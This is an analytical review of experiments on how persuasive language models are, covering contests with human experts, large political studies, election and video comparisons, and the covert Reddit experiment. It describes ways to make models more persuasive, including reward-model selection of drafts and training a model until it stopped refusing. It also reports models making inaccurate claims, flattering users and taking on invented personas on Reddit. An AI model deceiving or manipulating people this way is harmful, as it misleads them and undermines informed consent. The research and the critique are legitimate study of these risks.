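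The researchers tested whether the model, the subject or the format explained this variation, and none did on its own. An analysis combining all three accounted for 82% of the variation and estimated an advantage of 0.49 standard deviations for conversations over single messages. That estimate is fragile because the analysis fitted six numbers to only 12 results. It also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4 in persuasiveness relative to humans, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the analysis may be overfitted, meaning that it reflects chance features of these particular studies.

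The analysis pooled different kinds of human persuasion without testing whether the results depended on who the human persuaders were. Nearly half of its participants came from one study that compared a model with campaign videos, while the human material in the other studies ranged from original propaganda to messages written by survey participants.

### Choosing the humans

Outperforming an unmotivated survey participant doesn't show that a model can outperform a skilled persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by a team from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, addresses this problem most thoroughly. In experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, the team compared recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with five groups of human persuaders. Each participant discussed one of ten British policy issues with a partner, without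 knowing whether the partner was a person or an AI. The researchers then compared the change in participants' views with the change after a neutral chat.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect of the humans, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Best of 1,154 in a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
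| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All five leads were statistically significant. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves. The best persuaders in each group except the unselected laypeople could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters practice against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Debaters made more factual claims afterward, but the researchers estimated the gain in persuasion at only 1.0 points, which could be chance.

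The AI's apparent lead ranged from about 4 points to 8, depending on which group of humans it was compared with, but it led every group the researchers tried. In the first two experiments, the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's.

### Length and typing speed

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. To test how much length and speed mattered, the researchers had the AI write messages of about 55 words and delayed each by 92 seconds on average. The AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, to the same level as the coached debaters' (a difference of 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

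The restricted AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims strongly predicted persuasion (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be perfect prediction). Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The researchers conclude that the AI wins by supplying more information faster. That fits the data, but the restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

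In the experiment with human advisers, GPT-5's messages appeared at about the same intervals as the humans' but were four times as long. GPT-5 still won easily, which suggests that speed isn't essential. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans only 14. But in the 2025 debates, GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences per stage, so the humans wrote more, and GPT-4 still did at least as well. Shorter replies didn't make the conspiracy conversations noticeably less persuasive either, though those replies were still much longer than the debaters' messages.

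Liu and colleagues instead attributed their result to Claude's greater use of words that express total certainty, such as "completely". This probably doesn't explain AI persuasiveness in general, because the AI in the contest with experts used fewer such words than the humans and still won.

Whether it is fair to restrict the AI depends on the question. The restricted version is the better test of whether models argue more skillfully, word for word, and in it the AI only matched the best humans. Its effect was still about twice that of the unselected laypeople, so volume doesn't fully explain its persuasiveness. The unrestricted version is more realistic for predicting what happens when a campaign uses a chatbot, since nobody will slow the chatbot down. But the experiment also slowed the humans down. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and a professional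 working by text message could do both.

The format also favored the AI. Canvassers and debaters are used to speaking, but here they typed to strangers and couldn't draw on their voice, physical presence or an existing relationship. The results don't show how a model would compare with a canvasser at the door or with a friend.

### Donations, and views months later

In a last experiment, the team compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers on a task closer to the canvassers' own work. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the chat, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes Claude as more than three times as effective. That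 ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but Claude's lead of 14.7 pence is clear. Donating from a small bonus is still much easier than agreeing to a monthly payment.

The researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered about the policy issues, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their chat. By then, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

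## Large experiments on political opinions and votes

The contest with expert persuaders measured how far recent models could shift opinion on ten British issues, but the team varied little about the models except the length and speed of their replies. Hackenburg and colleagues had already varied much more in the British study, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025, to find out whether a model's persuasiveness comes mainly from its size, training, instructions or knowledge of the person. Other researchers have tested whether models affect voters' choice of candidate, how they compare with campaign videos, and whether they move people in the same direction as careful public discussion does.

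### 19 models and 707 issues

The 76,977 participants were 42,357 different people, counted once for each of the three studies they joined. Each person rated a political position on a 0–100 scale and explained the rating in writing. The positions covered subjects such as immigration, housing and public sector pay. Ten came from polls by the firm YouGov, and the researchers assembled the other 697 from YouGov's topic lists and from positions that GPT-4o wrote, half left-leaning and half right-leaning.

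One of 19 models then argued for the position. Participants could stop after two turns without losing pay, but on average they continued for seven turns, or nine minutes. The model argued for its assigned position even when the participant already agreed with it, which lowers the average effect. Across all versions tested, conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points overall and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed.

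The survey software randomly assigned the model, its instructions, its training and the information it had about the participant, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each separately.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points | Effect without the change, in points | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 | 6.1 | API |
| Conversation instead of one message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 | 6.9 | API |
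| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 | 10.6 | Open weights |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 | 8.6 | API |
| Choosing the best of several drafts (open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 | Open weights and fine-tuning service |
| Choosing the best of several drafts (commercial models) | 0.63 | 9.8 | API and fine-tuning service |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | 0.26 (not significant) | 7.3 | Open weights |
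| Instruction to give information | 2.29 | 8.3 | API |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 | API for the simplest version |

An ordinary API account is therefore enough to repeat about half of the study. The size comparison required open weights because the researchers had to give every model the same post-training. They also needed a supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, for part of the work. To choose between drafts, they trained a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI is closing that service to new jobs, so anyone who repeats this part will have to train a different model.

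### Size and training

Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. They gave open models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters the same 100,000 example chats to learn from. Among these models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points of persuasion. With commercial models included, the figure was 1.59 (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13), or

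gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(C / C₀)

where C is the new model's compute and C₀ is the old one's. A model with 100 times the compute of the largest models of early 2025 would gain about 3.2 points. Unlike in the earlier single-message experiment, a curve that levels off did not fit better than this formula.

Among commercial models alone, a tenfold increase in size was associated with only 0.32 points more opinion change, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), though both are probably much larger. Companies keep these sizes secret, so the researchers used outside estimates, whose errors could hide a real relationship. But the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o doesn't depend on those estimates if both versions share an underlying model.

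That gap shows that post-training can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show which part of post-training matters. The researchers therefore tried two ways of training models to persuade. In one, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study, which made no significant difference. Some of those conversations may have succeeded because the people in them were easy to persuade, in which case the models had little to learn from them.

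The other way used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would shift. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 draft replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This made open models 2.32 points more persuasive. The smallest, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

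Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial models. Llama is small enough to run on a laptop, but a much larger model, trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, chose every reply. A propagandist would have to obtain both the larger model and the conversations, or find out whether a small model can choose the replies too.

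The same technique added only 0.63 points to commercial models, and nothing in one of the two studies that tested it. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts are more consistent, so the reward model has less variation to choose from.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about training methods. They started with a version of the same small Llama model already altered to refuse less, and trained it on conspiracy websites until it stopped refusing altogether. Training it further on persuasive arguments made its texts more persuasive (d = 0.30). A final stage of training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing (d = 0.03).

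The two results may not conflict, because a model just trained on text from conspiracy websites can improve more from exposure to decent arguments than one trained on ordinary chats. Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment was also far smaller, with 835 people in five groups. Its personalized texts, written by GPT-4, did no better than a neutral text (d = −0.01). GPT-4 persuaded people in nearly every other experiment, so this one may not have been sensitive enough to detect ordinary effects.

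### Instructions, personal information and conversation

The British study used eight sets of instructions. A basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others prescribed techniques from research on human persuasion, such as tying an argument to the listener's own values (moral reframing) or drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing (deep canvassing). Both of these techniques did worse than the basic instruction.

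The most effective instruction told the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. The second most effective moved opinion 1.37 points more than the basic one. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the other techniques may still be effective when people use them. Deep canvassing, for example, relies on empathy, and people may find an AI less empathic than a human.

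The researchers also tested three kinds of personalization. The simplest gave the model the participant's first rating and written explanation. The other two added nine other facts, including age, party and trust in AI, and used all of this information to train the persuading model or the reward model. Personalization increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. A smaller sample would not have been enough to detect an effect of that size.

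Conversation had a clearer advantage, beating a 200-word message from the same model by 2.94 points with GPT-4o and 3.60 with GPT-4.5. (The paper gives the first difference as 41%, although 2.94 is 48% of the message's 6.1 points.) Some of this advantage may come from length, since a nine-minute conversation can contain many more than 200 words. In the later conspiracy experiment with GPT-5.2, where the single message answered the reader's own reasons, conversation was ahead by a similar 2.8 points.

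### More claims and less accuracy

To find out why some versions persuaded better, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the checkable factual claims from more than 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion (r = 0.77, though the interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of 0.30 points. When told to give information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

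Across all combinations of model, training and instructions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion, and for 75% among commercial models. This is strong evidence that the number of claims and persuasion are correlated, but the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own. An instruction to give facts may also change the tone, confidence or length of a model's replies.

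Extra claims also explain only a small part of the reward model's success. It raised the number of claims by only 1.15 per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added. The reward model must have been selecting for something else as well, perhaps the relevance of the claims.

A second model with web access rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81% were. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

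| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the best of several drafts (open models) | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to make up information (Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters) | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.5 |

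The instruction to give information also reduced the share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one study. In that study, GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate about 13 percentage points more often than those of GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older.

These ratings depend on an automatic checker. Two professional fact-checkers scored 198 messages, and their scores agreed well with the automatic checker's (r = 0.84). But all of those messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test doesn't cover the models that the automatic checker rated least accurate.

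Hackenburg and colleagues lean toward seeing false claims as a by-product of making many claims, rather than a cause of persuasion. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, having more inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion. Rand gave the same view in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of true ones and start making false claims.

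The instruction to fabricate information raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to test whether falsehoods make a model more persuasive. The conspiracy experiments tested this more directly, and a model arguing for a conspiracy theory was more persuasive when it was allowed to lie. Most of the British issues have respectable arguments on both sides, so a model can more easily argue either side without inventing any.

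The researchers also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the most effective model, training and instructions. They used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each combination would be, then examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These conversations moved opinion by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average conversation.

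### Choosing between candidates

Policy questions are often unfamiliar, so people may change their answers easily, but a choice between two well-known candidates should be harder to shift. Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which *Nature* published on the same day that *Science* published the British study.

Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of the candidates. The researchers told the model to be respectful, stick to facts and consider what the person had said. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the model would try to persuade them.

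Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the candidate a chatbot promoted rose by around 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale, and by more among people who had opposed that candidate. In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) report that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes. People who already supported the candidate became only slightly more supportive.

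The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, with models arguing for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, with models arguing for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. According to Nature Asia, a candidate's opponents again moved more than his supporters. In Massachusetts, an experiment on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs found double-digit effects, perhaps because most voters had thought less about psychedelics than about Trump.

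Vargiu and Nai compare these results with a realistic estimate that political advertising changes less than one vote in a hundred. The comparison is suggestive, but the experiment measured stated support and intentions rather than votes. A 3-point rise on a support scale could come entirely from committed Trump voters moving from 5 to 8 out of 100 without changing their vote. The advertising estimate also comes from other studies with different participants.

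About a third of the effect remained after a month. Conversations about policy worked better than those about personality. The researchers looked for 27 tactics in the models' messages, and giving facts was among the best predictors of success. Explicit appeals to vote and emotional appeals were rarer and less effective.

In all three countries, models that argued for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for the opponent, even though all of them had instructions to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai attribute this to imbalances in the models' knowledge. These particular right-leaning candidates' positions may also have been harder to defend with true statements. If so, the gap might not appear in another election.

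Hause Lin and David Rand worked on both this project and the British study, so the two are not independent evidence that facts persuade.

### Chatbots and campaign videos

Comparing chatbots with advertising is fairer when both are tested in the same experiment, as Chen and colleagues did in August 2025 with 12,988 Americans. They ran a follow-up in November with another 6,157 people and newer models. Some participants talked to a chatbot about whether illegal immigrants should pay in-state tuition fees, while others watched a 30–60 second video of a person arguing for the policy. The video added 13.5 supporters per 100 people and the chatbots added 20.3, a clear difference.

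A technical fault replaced the human video on the minimum wage with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues substituted a result from their earlier experiment, in which a video had turned 9.7 people per 100 against a higher minimum wage. They reduced this to 5.9 after adjusting for differences between the two samples. The chatbots' figure was 13.6, higher than both. In the earlier experiment, which used Claude 3.5, the researchers had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so newer models seem to have become more persuasive than humans.

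The chatbots had much more opportunity to persuade, though. They typically wrote 614 words over several turns, while the videos lasted a minute at most and could not respond to viewers. Each policy also had only one video, so a better one might have narrowed the gap. A campaign can also show a video to people who would not agree to discuss the minimum wage with a chatbot.

### Which models persuade best

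In November, the chatbots always argued against the participant's own view. These are the numbers of people per 100 they persuaded to adopt the opposite view, averaged across both policies and both sides.

| Model | Overall | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
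| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues describe the ranking as stable, with Claude first and Grok last. In August, Claude Sonnet 4 had also ranked first on both policies, and Grok 4 had ranked last on immigration. On the minimum wage, however, GPT-4.1 won over slightly fewer people than Grok 4 (11.7 compared with 12.7).

The overall column doesn't show how much the results depend on the instructions. GPT-5 did better than Claude with the plain prompt but came last with the information prompt. The overall estimates are also imprecise, with standard errors of 3 to 5 people per 100. On the minimum wage alone, where the estimates were more precise, Claude was clearly ahead of Grok (16.7 against 10.7), but its lead over GPT-5 (14.5) could be due to chance.

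The order is also unclear in results with newer models. In the 2026 conspiracy experiment, the order depended on which side the models argued. The contest with expert persuaders, which included models from the first half of 2026, found an effect of about 13 points on British policy issues. That is slightly above the 11.8 points for the best model in the 2025 study, but the issues and participants differed.

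In Britain, the same information prompt had especially helped two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Here it reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 people per 100 and nearly halved that of GPT-5. The prompt's effect evidently varies between releases, even from the same company. The subject may also matter, since many Americans already know the main facts about the minimum wage, while fewer Britons will have heard the main facts about each of the 707 positions tested there.

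Chen and colleagues looked for other explanations by having GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten tactics. Named sources and numbers had no detectable relation to persuasion. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition, had the strongest relation, and GPT-5 used them unusually often with the plain prompt. But a model may suggest a petition because the person already seems to agree, so it is unclear which caused which. Similarly, argumentative replies were associated with less persuasion, but they may have been a response to stubborn participants.

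The chatbots were also about twice as effective at persuading opponents of a policy to support it as at persuading supporters to stop supporting it. Support was the more left-wing position for both policies. Claude, for example, persuaded 26.2 people per 100 to support a policy and 11.8 per 100 to stop supporting one. The opponents and supporters were different people, so the gap could be due to the participants or the choice of policies as easily as to the models.

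### Chatbots and deliberative polls

All these experiments treat a larger shift as more persuasion, but they don't measure whether people's opinions become better founded. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes the deliberative poll as a standard for this. The poll's organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The change in their answers shows where people tend to move when they learn more and hear from the other side.

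Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Some were about taxes, energy or voting, and others were about how chatbots should behave. They had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models. Unlike in the other experiments, the researchers did not instruct the models to persuade. The treatment group discussed the proposals with their model, and the control group discussed travel.

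Proposals that had gained support through informed discussion in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the chats with the models. This pattern held for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01), but did not appear in the control group.

Unlike the deliberative polls, however, the chats did not bring people's opinions closer together. The polls had reduced the standard deviation of opinions by 0.13 on a 0–10 scale. After the chats, the standard deviation was about 0.1 higher, although the difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.07). The polls had also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the chats did not narrow it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect, though they did not test it, that models tell people what they want to hear, which fellow citizens from the other party are less likely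 to do.

A match in direction is also fairly weak evidence that the influence is benign. Models may have learned from many of the same expert sources as the people who wrote the briefing papers, and a bad argument can lead someone to the same conclusion. The experiment covers only models with no instruction to take a side, and the British study shows how much such an instruction can change.

The six models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, did not differ significantly in their effect on opinions. Perhaps models differ in persuasiveness mainly when someone asks them to persuade. But only about 43 people discussed each of the 12 topics with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

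### Why personalization looked so powerful in debates

The gain of 0.43 points in the British study seems hard to square with the debate trial, where GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of agreement by 81.2%. Dalmiere and colleagues convert that figure to Cohen's d with a standard formula:

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π = ln(1.812) × 0.551 = 0.33

In the British study, if ratings had a standard deviation of about 25 points, 0.43 points would be a d of only 0.02.

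But that figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The corrected interval for that effect, converted to d, runs from about −0.02 to 0.45, which includes the British result. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, because the debate trial was too small to distinguish a large benefit from almost none. The British study was large enough to show that the benefit was tiny in its setting.

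How much personal information helps probably also depends on the setting. In a conversation, the person soon tells the model what they think, so giving the model this information in advance saves a turn or two at most. A static message can't be adjusted to the reader's replies, so knowing the reader's reasons in advance should help more, although facts such as age and party made no difference in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment.

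Personalization can help only if different people respond to different arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as support for the view that arguments that work well on one group mostly work well on others. If so, a campaign would gain more from finding its best argument than from writing many personalized versions of it.

### Why some changes lasted longer than others

The amount of persuasion that survived varied widely between experiments.

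| Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own conspiracy theories (2024 trial) | 2 months | Almost all |
| Antisemitic conspiracy theories | 5 weeks | 49% |
| British political issues, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Election candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| British policy issues, contest with experts | 5–10 months | About 15% |

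The difference is partly due to how the figures were calculated. The figure for the 2024 trial uses only the treatment group's average, which hardly changed after the conversation. By that measure, about 80% of the change in the antisemitism experiment also remained. The 49% figure is lower because it accounts for drift in the control group. Comparing with a control group is better because it removes changes that would have happened anyway.

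The topics also differ. A belief about the Kennedy assassination rests on claims of fact, and someone who learns that a favorite piece of evidence is wrong may not hear it defended again for months. Opinions on immigration or taxes also depend on values and party loyalty, and people hear arguments for the other side in the news every day. This would explain why the effects on candidate preferences faded so much, and perhaps also why the effects on antisemitic beliefs, which are tied to hostility toward a group, faded more than the effects on conspiracy theories in the 2024 trial. No experiment has tested this explanation by giving the same people both kinds of conversation and following up on both at the same time.

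The 2024 result is also the exception, and it comes from a much smaller study than the British figure does. The best current estimate is that a conversation with a model like GPT-4o moves political opinions by about 9 points the same day, and that 3 or 4 of those points remain a month later.

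## Evidence from outside the survey: the Reddit experiment and the public debunking website

Nearly everyone in these experiments was paid to give a model several minutes of attention. A campaign or a propagandist would have to get that attention first. The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and a survey experiment measures only the second. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, the researcher Ethan Porter points out how hard it is to get people to engage with such chatbots outside an experiment.

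In survey chats, there is also nobody else to dispute the model's claims while the participant reads them, whereas in a campaign the rival candidate, journalists and friends can all answer. And people who agree to discuss immigration with a chatbot may hold their views less firmly than people who would delete its message. These differences suggest that surveys overstate the effect on the public. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, which a single short chat can't test.

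### Secret comments on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested language models by posting model-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, without telling its users. Users there post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it. If a comment makes the original poster reconsider, the poster awards it a symbol called a delta, which the researchers counted as a success.

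According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a model first screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

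For every post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, and a model chose among them in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted the winning reply, typically after about 15 minutes.

Some of the accounts used false identities, including a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The planned prompt, which Willison quotes on his blog, allowed the model to make up a persona and past experiences.

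| Comments | Share that earned a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% (13 to 25) |
| Generic | 17% (12 to 23) |
| Community aligned | 9% (5 to 14) |
| Human baseline | 3% (2 to 3) |

The draft ranks the personalized comments in the 99th percentile of the forum's regular users. It also claims that this approaches a level of persuasiveness that experts link to existential risk from AI, but a count of deltas on one forum is far from enough to support that claim.

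### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university and waited for its answer before informing users on 26 April, in a post reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service. According to Ho (2025), Reddit called the project an "improper and highly unethical experiment". It also said it had learned of the experiment only afterward, and it began making formal legal demands of the researchers, as 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports.

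The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Its ethics commission promised stricter scrutiny in future, including coordination with communities before such studies, but told the moderators that it had no legal power to stop publication. The researchers nevertheless abandoned the study after the backlash, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The short draft is therefore the main record of what they found.

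The researchers said the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They also pointed out that people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views. The university considered the risks minimal and the findings important, and thought suppressing the findings would be disproportionate.

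The moderators answered that people don't come to the forum to talk to an AI or to take part in experiments. They said they would have refused permission, and they objected to the profiling of users from their posting history. They also said that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the commission had approved to personalized ones without consulting it again. They argued that publication would encourage others to do the same. As a less intrusive alternative, they pointed to OpenAI's tests of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Such tests answer a narrower question, though, because the original posters never see the model's replies.

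The researchers had a reasonable case for hiding that a model wrote the comments, because a label could change how people read them. But that doesn't justify the invented identities, which people did not agree to by asking for counterarguments. The experiment could have gone ahead without the comment that posed as a rape survivor's, which passed the manual review for harmful content. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. By that definition, some of the comments were manipulation, since readers could not check a stranger's account of past abuse.

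### Why the Reddit results are weak

The comparison between models and humans was not randomized. People chose which posts to answer, and the human baseline counts all their direct replies, including hasty ones, while each model comment was the best of 16 drafts. The models answered only posts that had passed the filter, and the draft paper describes no such filter for the human comments. A model with an invented biography also had an advantage unrelated to the quality of its argument. The researchers did check that the models weren't winning just by replying sooner.

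The models commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analyzed only 478 because they discarded every post that later disappeared. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the reported success rates are too high. Assuming groups of equal size, those rates imply about 70 deltas. That is about 7% of all 1,061 posts, which is still above the human baseline, although the baseline might also fall if it included deleted posts. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 8%, but the comment count probably includes follow-up replies.

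A delta is also hard to interpret. The poster can award one for a small qualification to their view, and may do so partly out of politeness. Posters didn't rate their opinions before and after, and nobody followed up with them, so the experiment can't show how far their views moved or for how long. The posters had also come to the forum to have their views challenged, which makes them even less typical of the public than survey participants.

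The comparisons among the three conditions are more trustworthy than the comparison with people, because the software assigned posts to the conditions at random. The experiment's best-known claim, that models are three to six times as persuasive as people, depends on the comparison with people, which is its weakest. Among the three conditions, personal information made almost no difference, as in the large British study. Training on successful comments seems to have made the model less persuasive, although that condition, called "community aligned", used only GPT-4o, while the others used a mixture of models.

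The draft also reports that no user said they suspected a model had written the comments. This is useful evidence that model-written text can go unnoticed on a busy forum, regardless of how the deltas are interpreted.

### Visitors to DebunkBot

When their conspiracy trial came out in September 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand opened debunkbot.com to let the public try its method. Anyone could describe a conspiracy theory there and discuss it with a model. The site had over 30,000 visitors by January 2025, when Dollman analyzed its data, and more than 100,000 by the end of 2025 at the latest, according to Masters of Scale's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?*

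The visitors were not representative of the public. Among those who gave details, 89% were white and 68% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 11.5% for Republicans. More had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. Many had presumably read about the trial in the news.

Of those who finished, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% didn't change and 17% became more certain (figures are rounded). The unchanged group includes 6% of the total who rated their theory at 0 both before and after, so they couldn't become less certain. Without them, the share who became less certain is 65%. Another 9% started and finished at 100.

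These percentages give the direction of change but not its size, so they can't be compared with the trial's result, which is in points. There was also no control group to show how many visitors would have changed their rating anyway, so the 17% doesn't prove that debunking backfires.

A bigger problem is that the data leave out most visitors. The vast majority left before the end, and about a third of those who finished didn't allow the researchers to use their data. Dollman regrets that the people suspicious enough to withhold their data are the people such research most needs. Visitors who found the model unconvincing may also have been more likely to leave early.

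Many visitors may not have believed what they wrote. The model classified 44% of the descriptions as containing no conspiracy theory, and two thirds of the people who wrote those continued anyway. More than 1,000 visitors gave flat Earth as their theory, and some claimed that birds aren't real. The landing page invited people to test their beliefs against an AI, and Dollman thinks this made the conversation feel like a contest they would lose by changing their minds. Most of the visitors' replies were under 50 words, and many were just "ok" or "I'm not convinced".

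The website therefore adds little to what the controlled trials show about persuasion. It does show that some unpaid people will complete such a conversation and report less certainty afterward, even on a page that encourages them to resist. It also gives an idea of demand. News coverage of the trial brought in tens of thousands of people in four months, but most didn't stay, and few were the committed believers the method was meant for.

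### What it costs to reach people

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of getting people to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Their earlier survey experiments had found that a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for in-state tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, with about 5 points remaining five weeks later. They then tried three ways of recruiting people for chatbot conversations. To estimate the cost per lasting supporter, they divided the cost of each conversation by 0.05, the effect that remained after five weeks.

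| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through ads on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey firm Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
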